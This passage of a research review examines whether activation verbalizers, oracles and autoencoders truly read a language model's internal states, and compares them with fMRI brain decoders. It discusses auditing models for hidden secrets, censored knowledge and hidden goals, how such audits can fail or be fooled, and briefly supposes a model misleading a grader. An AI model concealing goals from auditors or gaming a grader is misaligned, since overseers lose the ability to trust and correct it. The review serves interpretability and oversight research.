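When the attributes no longer fitted the names, the verbalizer named the country that the target had learned in only 3 percent of cases, and the country suggested by the name in 94 percent. It would have looked fairly good if tested only on the original version, where it got every country right with Ministral and beat a text-only baseline that got 36 percent right from the names.

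Li and colleagues conclude that the verbalizer mostly reports its own knowledge, and one result in the table supports them. The verbalizer gave the original countries more often when the target had learned different ones (94 percent) than when the target had learned the original ones (72 percent), so training the target on the original countries can't have helped much.

The 94 percent has another possible explanation, however. The target also began as an ordinary Llama model, and learning that one Mohammad Aziz is French doesn't erase its older association between the name and Pakistan. The activation may carry that association, in which case the verbalizer did read the activation but missed the newer fact.

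The zeros in the fantasy version are also limited evidence, because they show that this method fails on wholly new facts but not which step fails. The target had learned the facts. It completed sentences such as "Gravos Brixuna is from" with 50 to 92 percent accuracy, depending on the attribute, whereas an untrained model scored zero. But this shows only that the facts were in the target's weights. A model that has just read "My name is Gravos Brixuna" may not have retrieved his favourite drink, and a verbalizer can't read a fact that isn't in the activation. The verbalizer also had to write words like "zephyrball" that it had never seen, which is harder than choosing the right sport from those it had seen.

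### Teaching the decoder the answers

If the verbalizer fails because the invented world is unfamiliar, training it on that world should help. Li and colleagues tried this with a larger fantasy dataset of 200 people and at most 10 possible values per attribute. The target learned about all 200 people, and the verbalizer learned about 160 of them before its training on activations. When tested on the other 40, the verbalizer now averaged 24 percent accuracy instead of zero.

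They then kept this verbalizer and replaced the target with a Llama model that had never encountered the invented people. Its activations could not contain anyone's favourite food. The scores are again in percent:

| Attribute | Verbalizer, both models trained | Verbalizer, only decoder trained | Patchscopes, both models trained | Patchscopes, only decoder trained | Linear probe, target trained |
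|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 20 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 18 |
| Food | 25 | 45 | 35 | 38 | 38 |
| Drink | 33 | 28 | 33 | 34 | 30 |
| Music genre | 23 | 23 | 47 | 42 | 20 |
| Sport | 15 | 26 | 34 | 35 | 25 |
| Board game | 28 | 28 | 43 | 50 | 20 |
| Average | 24 | 27 | 35 | 37 | 25 |

On average, both methods scored slightly higher with the target that had learned nothing, so there is no sign that the target's knowledge contributed anything. The averages are more reliable than the individual rows because, with only 40 test people, a score of 25 percent has a standard error of about 7 points. Patchscopes scores higher than the trained verbalizer partly because a correct answer from any insertion layer counts.

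A faithful verbalizer could score above zero with the untrained target, although Li and colleagues say it would score zero. If it has learned the ten foods of the invented world, it will sometimes name the right one by luck, in 10 percent of cases if all ten are equally common and more often if some are more common than others. Li and colleagues don't report how well a decoder would do by always giving the most common answer.

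The small label sets also make it hard to tell how the verbalizer got its correct answers. In the condition where both models were trained, the verbalizer had learned nothing about the 40 test people, so the rise from zero may only mean that it had learned which foods and sports exist. In the other condition, Li and colleagues say the verbalizer knew the names, so it may have remembered some of the answers. Either way, a decoder can score 24 percent on a target's knowledge without reading that knowledge from the activations.

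The linear probe was meant to test whether the activations contained the facts. It used the activation at the last token of "My name is" plus the name, and it averaged 25 percent on the held-out people, about the same as the verbalizer. Li and colleagues think the probe's answers more likely came from the activations, since a probe has no knowledge of the world. But a probe learns which labels are common, and that might account for most of its score. It was also trained on only 160 people, with 4,096 numbers for each. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the activations contained facts the verbalizer failed to report. For countries, there was little to find, because the target model itself completed only 20 percent of them correctly.

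A further experiment used Patchscopes and the shuffled attributes, changing one model at a time. In the first ten layers, accuracy was 1 to 3 percent when an ordinary Llama model was both target and decoder, 2 to 3 percent when only the target was trained on the shuffled facts, and 19 to 35 percent when both were. The decoder's knowledge clearly matters, but the results table omits the most informative combination, a trained decoder with an untrained target. A score of around 30 percent there would mean that the target's knowledge is irrelevant, while a score of 2 percent would mean that both models have to know the facts, which would be a much milder problem.

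Li and colleagues suggest that verbalizers may have to be trained on the same data as their targets. That would bring back the confound, because a correct answer could again come from either model. It also may not improve the verbalizer's answers. Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles got worse at naming a secret word after training on activations from a model with that secret.

### Reading facts the decoder never learned

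Activations can pass some knowledge to a decoder that lacks it. In another test by Li and colleagues, the target had learned shuffled attributes for each person, while the decoder had learned only the original ones. The target read a list of one person's shuffled attributes ending in "Their name is", and the decoder had to give the name. The decoder couldn't match the list to a person on its own, but it produced part of the right name in 3 percent of cases with activations from layer 20 and in 14 percent with activations from layer 31, the last one tested. When neither model had learned the shuffled attributes, the decoder never produced any part of the right name.

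The researchers discount this result, with some justification. The target was about to write the first name, and they inserted its activation at the same layer of a closely related model, which only had to finish the calculation. The decoder never produced a full name. Still, the first name came from the target's knowledge, not the decoder's. The result suggests that a fact is easiest to read when the target has just retrieved it for use, and the target has little need to retrieve one when it reads "My name is Mohammad Aziz".

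Karvonen and colleagues provide stronger evidence. The original PersonaQA was not public, so they rebuilt it with 100 people and 500 texts about each. They used only the shuffled version, because its attributes can't be inferred from the names but are still ordinary words that occur in the oracle's training data. They trained each oracle on activations from the original model and then applied it, unchanged, to a copy of that model trained on the texts. They gave the copy "My name is" followed by a person's name, and asked the oracle questions such as "What is this person's favorite food?"

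On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5 percent with an untrained decoder to about 14 percent with the full training mixture. On Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35 percent, and the choice of training data made no measurable difference. None of these decoders had been trained on the facts, so their correct answers couldn't have come from their own knowledge of them.

However, the comparison with an untrained decoder doesn't rule out guessing, because training also teaches an oracle to give short, definite answers, and a decoder that often answers "football" will sometimes be right. The habitual answers "book" and "song" inflated some of the hit rates that Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured. A better baseline would be the same oracle reading the same names from the model before it learned the biographies. Many attribute values in the rebuilt dataset belong to only three to five of the 100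 people, so always giving one of those values would score 3 to 5 percent. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain 35 percent, but it could account for a good part of 14 percent.

We also don't know how high a perfect decoder would score. Karvonen and colleagues had only three to five examples of each value, too few to train a probe to measure how much information the activations contain. They mention the 25 percent that Li and colleagues' probe reached, but that probe chose among at most 10 labels on a different dataset, so its score is little evidence of what a perfect decoder would score here.

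The fine-tuned models' own knowledge was fragile too. They were right more than 80 percent of the time when asked openly for someone's favourite sport, but only about 55 percent of the time, close to chance, on yes-or-no questions such as "Is Maria Silva's favorite sport hockey?" Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the activations may not represent the facts robustly. If so, 14 percent could be a large share of what is readable. The oracles for Qwen and Llama did better on the yes-or-no questions than the fine-tuned models themselves, which would be surprising if the oracles were only guessing, provided the wrong options were as popular as the right ones.

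### Censored topics

Censorship offers a more natural test than invented biographies. Chinese developers train their models to avoid or misreport certain political subjects. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found that the Qwen3 models occasionally answer questions on these subjects truthfully, so the models still contain some of the suppressed facts. An oracle might be able to read those facts from the activations while the model gives a censored answer.

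The researchers who tested an activation oracle on incomplete word problems also tried this with three prompts, about the persecution of Falun Gong practitioners, the 1989 events at Tiananmen Square and the detention camps for Uyghurs. The oracle distinguished these sensitive topics from harmless ones every time, but anyone could do that by reading the prompt.

They then gave an ordinary copy of Qwen the transcript, without activations, and asked it the same questions. It did about as well as the oracle on most prompts. On the Uyghur and Falun Gong prompts, it gave more detail about what the model was leaving out.

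Without activations in its own input, the oracle disclosed censored information more readily, and its answers on Falun Gong and Tiananmen were sometimes better than with them. The oracle had started as a copy of Qwen3, so it had the same suppressed facts. The researchers suspect that training it to answer questions about hidden instructions and similar matters had weakened its censorship. An auditor might have mistaken the oracle's own knowledge for secrets read from the target.

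Three prompts are too few to measure how often this happens. The results also don't show that the activations lacked the censored facts. The target and the oracle had both learned those facts, so even a perfect reading of the activations would have looked the same as the oracle recalling the facts from its own memory.

### Giving the two models different facts

The remedy is to test decoders on facts that only one of the two models has. There are four possible combinations:

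| | Decoder lacks the fact | Decoder has the fact |
|---|---|---|
| **Target has the fact** | A correct answer comes from the activation or from luck | A correct answer could come from either model |
| **Target lacks the fact** | A correct answer is luck | A correct answer comes from the decoder or from luck |

Most benchmarks of factual knowledge use only the top right cell. Write $a_{TD}$ for the decoder's accuracy, where $T$ is 1 if the target has the facts and 0 if it doesn't, and $D$ is the same for the decoder. Then

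$$\text{reading} = a_{10} - a_{00}, \qquad \text{own knowledge} = a_{01} - a_{00}$$

A trustworthy decoder has a large first difference and a second difference near zero. Both are necessary because a decoder might read new facts well and still fill every gap from its own memory, and an auditor couldn't tell which statements came from the target model and which from the decoder. In the test with names, the first difference reached 14 points at the last layer. Researchers can measure the second difference by training a decoder on invented facts and then using it on a target model that has never been given them.

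Another test is to give the two models conflicting facts and count how often the decoder reports each version. The shuffled PersonaQA came close to this by accident, because the decoder's expectations about names contradicted what the target had learned. For countries, the decoder reported the answer it expected 94 percent of the time and the one the target had learned 3 percent of the time. A deliberate version would train the decoder on a claim that the original target neither learned nor could infer. The target's activation could then not contain that claim, which removes the ambiguity about Mohammad Aziz and Pakistan.

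Fine-tuning is the easiest way to create such differences between the target model's knowledge and the decoder's. It suits audits of what fine-tuning has added to a model, since a decoder trained on the original model lacks those additions. It is less useful for facts from the original training, which both models share. Li and colleagues propose using models whose training data end at different dates, so that the target has learned about events the decoder hasn't.

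A decoder that lacks the target model's knowledge usually has to come from a different model, which can introduce other errors. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), a Qwen decoder that read activations from other model families did worse than a copy of the target on almost all the factual tasks, though it was competitive on more general questions about meaning. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* attributes this to small errors in translating between the two models' activations, which are enough to lose a specific name or attribute. A low score from a different model's decoder may therefore reflect poor translation rather than the decoder's lack of knowledge.

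*Faithful Activation Verbalization* uses separate models to turn activations into text and to answer questions from that text, which at least shows where outside knowledge could enter. Its best decoder for Llama activations was built on a Qwen model with four billion parameters, but the model that answers the questions has 32 billion and can add many facts itself. If the text contains only a name and the answer contains a country, the country came from the second model.

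These tests also need a probe to confirm that the activation contains the fact, which is most likely when the target is about to use it. The decoder must also be able to reply that it found nothing, since that is the right answer whenever the target lacks the fact. Current oracles aren't trained to do this. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles often answer even with low confidence. Bauer and colleagues suspect that the older training questions encourage guessing, because the activations often don't contain the answers.

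## Does the decoder work on new content and on other models?

Researchers train a decoder on particular inputs from a particular brain or model, but they usually want to use it more widely. An auditor might use it on a new prompt about a familiar topic, a prompt about a topic missing from its training data, or activations from a different model. Most published scores come from new inputs of familiar kinds. These scores are seldom enough for an auditor looking for a secret, because researchers can't deliberately include a secret in the training data if they don't know it.

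### New pictures of familiar things

Research on picture decoders shows how a good score on new inputs can mislead. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) re-examined two methods that turn fMRI scans into realistic images of what a person was looking at. In both, a linear regression translates the scan into features, which are lists of numbers that other networks use to represent images and captions. A diffusion model, the kind of network used in text-to-image tools, then draws a picture from the features. The diffusion model has the same role as the language model in a text decoder, and it can draw a convincing picture whatever the scan contained.

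Both methods had done well on the Natural Scenes Dataset, which has about 30,000 scans per person. The test images were new to the decoders but fairly similar to the training images. Shirakawa and colleagues found that the dataset's images form only about 40 clusters, which training and test images share. A single word, such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis", describes each cluster. A decoder can therefore score well by working out which cluster an image belongs to and drawing a typical member.

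To test this, they removed one cluster at a time from the training data and checked whether the features predicted for its images were closest to the right cluster. Random guessing would be right one time in 40, but for many clusters the regression was never right, because it placed the images in clusters it had trained on. It did far better with a training set of the same size that included the cluster.

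The decoders also did poorly on Deeprecon, a dataset with different categories for training and testing. When people had looked at simple geometric shapes, the decoders produced realistic pictures of something else. An older, simpler method gave faithful results on both datasets, so the scans didn't cause the failures.

The reason lies in how linear regression works. With $N$ training images, the features it predicts for a new scan are always a weighted sum of the features it trained on:

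$$\hat y = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, y_i$$

Here $y_i$ holds the features of training image $i$, and the weight $m_i$ depends on how the new scan relates to the training scans. A weighted sum can still describe something new if the training images differ in enough ways. But if they form a few tight clusters, the sums vary mainly along the directions that separate those clusters. Shirakawa and colleagues call this "output dimension collapse" and expect that it may be even worse in more flexible networks.

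In their simulations, adding clusters without increasing the total amount of data eventually let the regression recognise clusters it had not been trained on. The number of clusters needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions, not exponentially. More varied training data can therefore solve the problem even when more data of the same kind may not.

A common measure, pairwise identification, hides the failure. It asks whether a prediction is closer to the true image than to another test image chosen at random. Suppose the test images fall into $k$ equally large categories, and the decoder cannot tell images within a category apart but picks correctly between categories with probability $q$. Its expected accuracy is

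$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{1}{2} + \left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right) q$$

With 40 categories and $q = 1$, pairwise accuracy is 98.75 percent, although the decoder cannot tell one giraffe from another. In the experiment with removed clusters, pairwise accuracy often stayed above chance even when the decoder never identified the right cluster.

Choosing the best of several outputs can make a decoder look even more accurate than it is. One of the two original studies had generated five images per scan and shown the one most similar to the true image. Shirakawa and colleagues repeated this after shuffling each voxel's values across the test scans, which destroyed the connection between scans and images. They still obtained convincing pictures, because with so few kinds of output, one of five attempts often resembles the target.

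The decoders could still have used information from the real scans. A decoder needs such information to choose the right one of 40 clusters, and one that does so will beat a null model. But it is a mistake to credit the scan with the rest of the picture. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to decode mental images, describes the extreme case, in which the generator produces its typical example of the category. A text decoder could do the same by identifying a topic and writing a typical sentence about it.

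### Zebras, surfers and airplanes

The text decoder CorText seems to do better. In *Brain-language fusion enables interactive neural readout and in-silico experimentation*, Bosch, Anthes and colleagues (2025) divided the brain into regions and trained a small network for each one to turn that region's activity into tokens for the language model Llama 3.1. Llama then describes what the person saw or answers questions about it. They trained CorText on the Natural Scenes Dataset, which Shirakawa and colleagues criticised.

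CorText clearly uses the scans. On a measure of how well a caption fits the image, its typical score for one participant was 0.81, compared with 0.87 for human captions. A version trained on shuffled scans typically scored 0.46 and wrote roughly the same sentence every time. Artificially increasing the activity of face-selective areas also made CorText mention people more often, but people appear throughout the training data, so this result doesn't show whether CorText can describe unfamiliar content.

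To test their decoder on unfamiliar content, Bosch and colleagues trained three more versions on one participant's scans, each without any images of zebras, surfers or airplanes respectively. The version trained without zebras described them as horses or giraffes, often in a suitable landscape. The researchers didn't expect it to use the word "zebra", since they had withheld that word from its training.

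They then asked each version whether the person had been looking at a zebra, a surfer or an airplane. The versions without zebras and without surfers always chose the missing category correctly when they gave a usable answer. The version without airplanes was right 58.3 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing.

Bosch and colleagues conclude that CorText generalises to categories it has never seen. They also consider a simpler explanation, that a version trained with surfers and airplanes but not zebras could choose "zebra" correctly by ruling out the other two. They therefore trained another version without any of the three categories, and it also did well.

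That makes it unlikely that CorText answers by elimination, but it could still be selecting from known categories. Suppose CorText decodes a zebra as a giraffe on a savanna. Llama already represents a zebra as more like a giraffe than like a surfer or an airplane, so it can pick the right answer without any zebra-specific information from the scan. A harder test would offer "zebra", "horse" and "giraffe", and check whether CorText chooses "zebra" more often for scans of people viewing zebras than for scans of people viewing horses.

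The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. In both, the decoder mapped unfamiliar content to similar, familiar content. This generalisation is useful, because a decoder that outputs "horse" when a person sees a zebra has still identified a large animal. But the decoder misses the detail that makes the content new, and the language model fills in a familiar detail instead.

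Verbalizers can make the same kind of substitution. The inverter that turned Pizza Hut Park into the Emirates Stadium replaced the name with another from the same category. If a model had a motive unlike any in the verbalizer's training data, the verbalizer might well output the nearest familiar motive, and an auditor would have no reason to doubt it.

Testing whether a decoder works on new content requires holding out a whole kind of content, not just individual examples. When Blasi Núñez and colleagues trained a verbalizer to name secret words, it also improved on seven words it had not trained on, so memorising those words can't explain the improvement. But the new secrets were also ordinary words trained into the model in the same way, so the result doesn't show that the verbalizer would recognise a hidden goal.

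d'Ascoli and colleagues report that their brain decoder can decode words it wasn't trained on. This shows that the decoder isn't limited to a fixed list of words, but the result can be less impressive than it sounds, because an unseen word may still be close in meaning to several training words.

### Using another person's decoder

A decoder can fail on another person's brain even when the content is familiar, because it has learned what activity in particular voxels means, and a voxel in one person's brain has no exact counterpart in another's. In 2023, Tang and colleagues found that their fMRI decoder, which searches for the wording that best explains a scan, did substantially worse when they trained it on other people's scans instead of the participant's own.

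Tang and Huth later solved part of this problem by translating between brains. They worked with three participants and decoded each one with the help of the other two, whom they call references. For each reference, they trained a decoder on 10 hours of stories. The person to be decoded and the references also listened to the same stories or watched the same silent films, and a linear model learned to predict the reference's activity from that person's activity. If $r_g(t)$ is the activity of the person to be decoded at time $t$ and $r_f(t)$ that of a reference, the converter $C$ makes

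$$\sum_t \left\| r_f(t) - C\, r_g(t) \right\|^2$$

small. (The published method may add a penalty on large weights, as such regressions usually do.) To decode a new story, Tang and Huth converted the person's scans into the reference's voxels, ran the reference's decoder on them and combined the evidence from both references. They hadn't used the test story to train the decoders or the converters.

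Text from the borrowed decoders scored 9.2 standard deviations above chance on BERTScore with 70 minutes of shared stories, and 8.3 with 70 minutes of silent films. A decoder trained on 10 hours of the person's own scans scored 15.3, so the borrowed decoders reached 60 and 54 percent of that score with about an eighth of the data from the person. They also outperformed decoders trained only on the same amount of the person's own data.

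The films had no speech, so the converter couldn't have decoded them from the person's brain responses to particular spoken words. It must have relied on something that films and stories have in common, probably the people, places and actions they depict. The language model's fluency can't explain the scores either, because they are measured relative to chance.

The films are also useful in practice because many people who have trouble producing language also have trouble understanding it, so they can't easily provide hours of scans while listening to stories. Live Science's *AI 'brain decoder' can read a person's thoughts* covers a February 2025 journal version of the work, which again used 70 minutes of shared material.

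A decoder trained on a person's own brain scans is still better if that person can provide the data. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) used 13.5 hours of scans from each of eight people and found that collecting more data from each participant improved decoding more than adding participants did.

### Another model family

Language models from different developers also represent the same content differently. Li and colleagues tested whether a verbalizer built on Ministral could decode Llama's activations. They trained it directly on those activations, using the same question-and-answer data as for their other verbalizers. Patchscopes needs no training when a model decodes its own activations, but here they fitted an affine map (a linear map plus an offset) from Llama's activations to Ministral's. For both methods, they took activations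 from Llama's layer 15 and inserted them at Ministral's first layer.

| Task | Trained verbalizer, Llama | Trained verbalizer, Ministral | Patchscopes, Llama | Patchscopes, Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Food's country | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
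| Product's company | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The trained verbalizer's average score falls from 0.64 to 0.08. The scores in the Llama column appear to be averages over 15 layers, but the scores for layer 15 alone are similar, except that the score for a food's country drops to 0.30. Patchscopes' scores change less because they were already low with these settings within Llama.

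Ministral named most of the currencies from the text and from its own activations, but it failed with Llama's activations. This shows that having the answers in memory isn't enough, and that Ministral also has to recover which country the text mentioned. The result fits the view that successful verbalizers recover the input and then answer from memory.

Ministral's language prior alone should score above 0.00, because a verbalizer that always answered "euro" should get some countries right. The zero suggests that the unfamiliar activations kept Ministral from producing even a sensible answer, much as inserting zeros can disrupt a model more than inserting nothing. A proper null would measure the answers its language prior produces without that disruption.

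The question-and-answer data may have been too limited to teach Ministral a new representation, so the failure doesn't prove that activations can't pass between model families. The decoder in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* did transfer between families for general questions about meaning.

### Fine-tuned copies

A fine-tuned copy starts with the original model's weights, so it is much closer to the original than a model from another family is. A decoder trained on the original can therefore often read the copy's activations without retraining. Karvonen and colleagues used their oracles this way on models fine-tuned on new facts, and Torrielli and colleagues did the same with autoencoders on models that hinted at "moon", "ship" or "snow".

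Bersia and Gaintseva did the same with versions of Qwen3-8B that hinted at one of five secret words. An oracle trained on the original model named the word 93 percent of the time when the version was giving a hint. It did worse on versions trained to refuse questions about the secret.

Oracles trained on activations from one of the fine-tuned models became worse at identifying that model's secret. The effect was clearest for models that were trained only on the word game and were willing to give hints. Even when closely related words counted as correct, the success rate was 99 percent for the original oracle, 86 percent for oracles trained on models with other secrets, and 51 percent for oracles trained on a model with the same secret. The affected oracles therefore weren't just using synonyms.

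The blind spot is in the oracle, not in the model it reads. Bersia and Gaintseva trained a model with two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", and gave its activations to oracles that had each been trained on a model with one of those secrets. The "leaf" oracle gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the "moon" oracle did the reverse.

They also located the change inside the oracle. Removing the oracle's fine-tuning from only layers 18 to 23 restored more of the secret word's probability than removing it from other layers. This is better evidence than the probes that still detected the word in a failing oracle. In their tests on the target models, examples from the same models appeared in both the training and test data, so a probe could succeed by recognising the model instead of the word. The probes inside the oracle could have done the same if their tests used the same kind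 of split.

The drop from 99 to 86 percent also matters to an auditor because it affected secrets that the oracles hadn't trained on. In this experiment, training an oracle on a fine-tuned model's activations also made it worse at reading other models. The oracle trained on the original model was the safest choice, even though it hadn't trained on the model under audit. The study covers one base model and five words, and the differences were smaller for the models that refused questions.

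### Decoders that go out of date

A decoder can also stop working because the model it reads keeps training. Dingeto (2026) measured this with linear probes on small models in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*. Probes that worked at first were close to chance after the model had trained for another 1,500 steps. They were also at chance on models that had started from a different random seed, in all six pairs tested.

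The information was still there. Dingeto ran the old and new models on the same texts and fitted an affine map between their activations:

$$h_{\text{old}}(x) \approx A\, h_{\text{new}}(x) + b$$

Fitting $A$ and $b$ requires no labels, only activations from both models for each text $x$. With the map, the old probes worked as well as probes trained on the new model in all nine cases. A pure rotation recovered only about half of the loss, so training had also stretched or skewed the representation.

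*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found less severe changes in larger models. Duan trained probes on models with two and seven billion parameters to detect harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations and prompts that a model should refuse, then tested the same probes after an update to the model. Duan counted a fall of at least 0.05 in AUROC as a large drop.

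Quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, caused a large drop in only 1.9 percent of 840 comparisons. Fine-tuning with small sets of added weights caused one in 43 percent, and combining the two methods in 54 percent. The damage also depended on what the probe detected. Across all updates, 57 percent of the comparisons for personal information showed a large drop, compared with 8 percent of those for refusal.

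An affine map again repaired the probes. In another 216 comparisons, 111 probes needed repair, and all of them met Duan's standard afterwards, which required regaining only half of the lost AUROC. Many recovered almost completely. The probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations made the probes much worse, so the repair depended on a real correspondence between the two models.

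These numbers help explain why verbalizers often work on fine-tuned copies without adjustment. Even after fine-tuning, only 14 percent of Duan's comparisons fell below an AUROC of 0.70. But both studies tested probes, and a verbalizer might lose accuracy faster or more slowly. The loss would also be harder to notice, because a verbalizer that can no longer decode the activations can still write fluent descriptions. Anyone who reuses a verbalizer after a model update should repeat its tests with known answers.

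### How to interpret a successful transfer

The meaning of a successful transfer depends on whether the decoder could have read the new brain or model at all. Suppose a verbalizer trained on one model answers 60 percent of factual questions correctly when given the activations of another model, trained from a different random seed. Nobody has aligned the two models' activations, and probes trained on the first model perform at chance on the second. The verbalizer probably can't read those activations either, so most of its correct answers must come from its own knowledge and cues in the questions.

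Activations from a model trained with a different seed would make a useful control for verbalizers. They are more realistic than random vectors because they are real activations from the same text, but they represent it in a form that the verbalizer hasn't learned. A probe should confirm that the two models' representations differ, because success without alignment isn't suspicious when the representations are similar, as with a fine-tuned copy.

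Now suppose researchers use other texts to fit an affine map between the two models, and the verbalizer's score rises to 75 percent. The map can't have learned the answers to the test questions, and the verbalizer's own knowledge hasn't changed, so the extra 15 points suggest that the two models represent some of the same information in related ways.

For this argument to work, the map must be fitted on separate, unlabeled data, and a map fitted to mismatched pairs must fail. The researchers also need to test the decoder's answers, because a close match between activations isn't enough. Zhang and Xin's translated activations closely matched the real ones in direction but still ruined the larger model's answers.

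Two models that read the same text will both represent much of that text, so a decoder could transfer perfectly from one to the other while only doing text inversion. Successful transfer can show that the models share structure, but not that the decoder recovers privileged information.

Alignment can even remove what an auditor is looking for. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector $\delta$ to every activation, and $\delta$ encodes the model's secret:

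$$h_{\text{new}}(x) = h_{\text{old}}(x) + \delta$$

The best map back to the original model is then $A = I$ and $b = -\delta$, which subtracts the secret from every activation and changes nothing else. Real fine-tuning is less uniform, but Blasi Núñez and colleagues found secret words in the differences between fine-tuned and original activations, and such a map learns to remove those differences. Duan's probes wouldn't reveal this problem, because they detect properties of the prompt that both versions of a model can represent. An auditor who wants to know what fine-tuning added should therefore also run the decoder on the activations before mapping them.

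## How many of the decoder's statements are false, and can they be spotted?

Even a good decoder can include fabricated details in its descriptions, so an auditor has to decide which sentences to believe. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives an example in which a description of activations from a rhyme about a rabbit and a carrot included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as part of the text, though the rhyme did not contain it. Anyone with the text can catch such an error, but error rates for claims about the text only roughly indicate how often a decoder is wrong about a model's reasoning.

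### Themes, names and details

To measure those rates, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split each description into claims that the text could confirm or refute, then judged whether each claim was true and how specific it was. For example, one text was about Korean historical records. A claim about its theme might be that it concerns records of the Joseon dynasty. More specific claims name an entity, such as a historical figure called Jungjong, and the most specific give details such as alleged quotations.

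One description included the false claim that this text refers to "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". That is the Korean name of the Annals of the Joseon Dynasty, the best-known records of that court. A decoder that had recovered only the topic and had to name a source would very likely pick it.

Most of the false claims were related to the text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), which retrained autoencoders with Anthropic's code, found that 64 percent of the Opus autoencoder's claims about themes were correct, compared with 28 percent of its claims about entities and 24 percent of those about details. Anthropic's researchers therefore read descriptions for their themes and distrust the specifics.

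That is sensible, but themes are also easier to get right by luck, because many texts are formal or historical. Checking the same claims against unrelated texts would measure this. If 30 percent of theme claims and 2 percent of detail claims also fitted a randomly chosen text, themes would score 0.49 and details 0.22 on the normalised scale from null to ceiling, a much smaller gap than in the raw figures. A claim that a model set a variable to mislead a grader is closer to a detail than to a theme, so the lower rates are probably the relevant ones for an auditor.

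The autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models do worse. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, had a language model label each claim as supported by the text, contradicted by it, or neither. They also gave the descriptions, without the text, to a model that had to pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates. These are the results in percent:

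| Autoencoder for | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the description in such claims | True continuation picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 74.8 | 98.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1 | 67.5 | 96.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3 | 55.4 | 98.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4 | 56.9 | 99.0 |

So a description can identify its text almost perfectly even when the text doesn't support most of its claims. But the first column overstates the share of false claims, because autoencoders often describe what the model expects to come next. The text so far can't support such a claim, even when the claim is right about the model.

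Lek and colleagues quote an example of this mixture. In the source text, Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description is correctly about someone's real name, but gives that name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. The last two resemble the true surname, so the decoder may have recovered some of its spelling. The three names also contradict each other, which a reader can notice without the source text. Such contradictions are among the easiest signs of invention to spot, though a consistent description may be just as false.

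### Whether training makes the statements truer

In the Claude autoencoders, the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as a sign that the round-trip training doesn't directly encourage the decoder to make things up.

On open models, two groups using different judges found that the decoder's statements became less accurate during training. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B started the round-trip training with 21 percent of its claims true and ended with 7.6 percent. Lek and colleagues repeated Anthropic's recipe on three models, from the Qwen, Gemma and Apertus families, and the share of unsupported claims rose in all three. They report correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between the quality of reconstruction and an index that combines unsupported claims with defects in the writing.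 The direction of these correlations matters more than their size, since any two quantities that drift steadily during training will correlate.

The autoencoders' descriptions conveyed more specific information as this training went on, but they also made more unsupported claims. Lek and colleagues tested how specific the descriptions were with pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They asked a reader model about one text and gave it either that text's description or the description of the other text in the pair. Before the round-trip training, the right description made the correct answer about two to three times as probable as the wrong description did. Within a few hundred steps, the ratio was between three and eleven.

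It isn't clear why the Claude autoencoders didn't show the decline. They are based on larger models, and the researchers used different judges and different rules for what counts as false.

### Why decoders invent details

The Korean title suggests that the language prior is one cause, but the evidence is indirect. Bauer and colleagues observed that their oracles hallucinated less as they received more activations. The relation was roughly linear, as we would expect if the additional evidence were outweighing the prior. A direct test would be to run the decoder on null activations and count how many of its usual false claims still appear.

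The warm start on Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking may also cause false statements. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this directly by altering Claude's guesses before training and checking what remained afterwards. When the researchers added the sentence that Carthage must be destroyed to every guess, the round-trip training removed it within 100 of 780 steps. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it used up space in a length-limited description without helping the reconstructor. When they instead had Claude work a love of Carthage into the wording, mentions fell to 0.6 percent of descriptions within 200 steps.

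False statements about the text proved much harder to remove. For one warm start, the researchers asked Claude for guesses that were related to the text but untrue. After the full training, only 0.7 percent of that autoencoder's claims were true, compared with 7.6 percent after a normal warm start. The truth of the initial guesses therefore matters. But false guesses can't be the only cause, because the share of true claims fell during later training even after the normal warm start. The experiment doesn't show whether speculation does any harm by itself. Testing that would require comparing Claude's guesses about a model's thoughts with plain summaries of the same texts. The researchers also used only one small model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's configuration.

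Questions may be a third cause, because a decoder can make up a story based on the question. The best evidence comes from *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, which tested several verbalizers on 250 one-sentence summaries of patients' cases. Each verbalizer received only the last token's activation. The question-answering verbalizers had to answer "What is the patient's name?" directly. The new method's inverter never received the question, and a separate model looked for a name in the inverter's text.

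| Method | Correct name | Invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Activation Verbalizer | 8% | 87% |
| Activation oracle | 1% | 99% |
| LatentQA | 9% | 90% |
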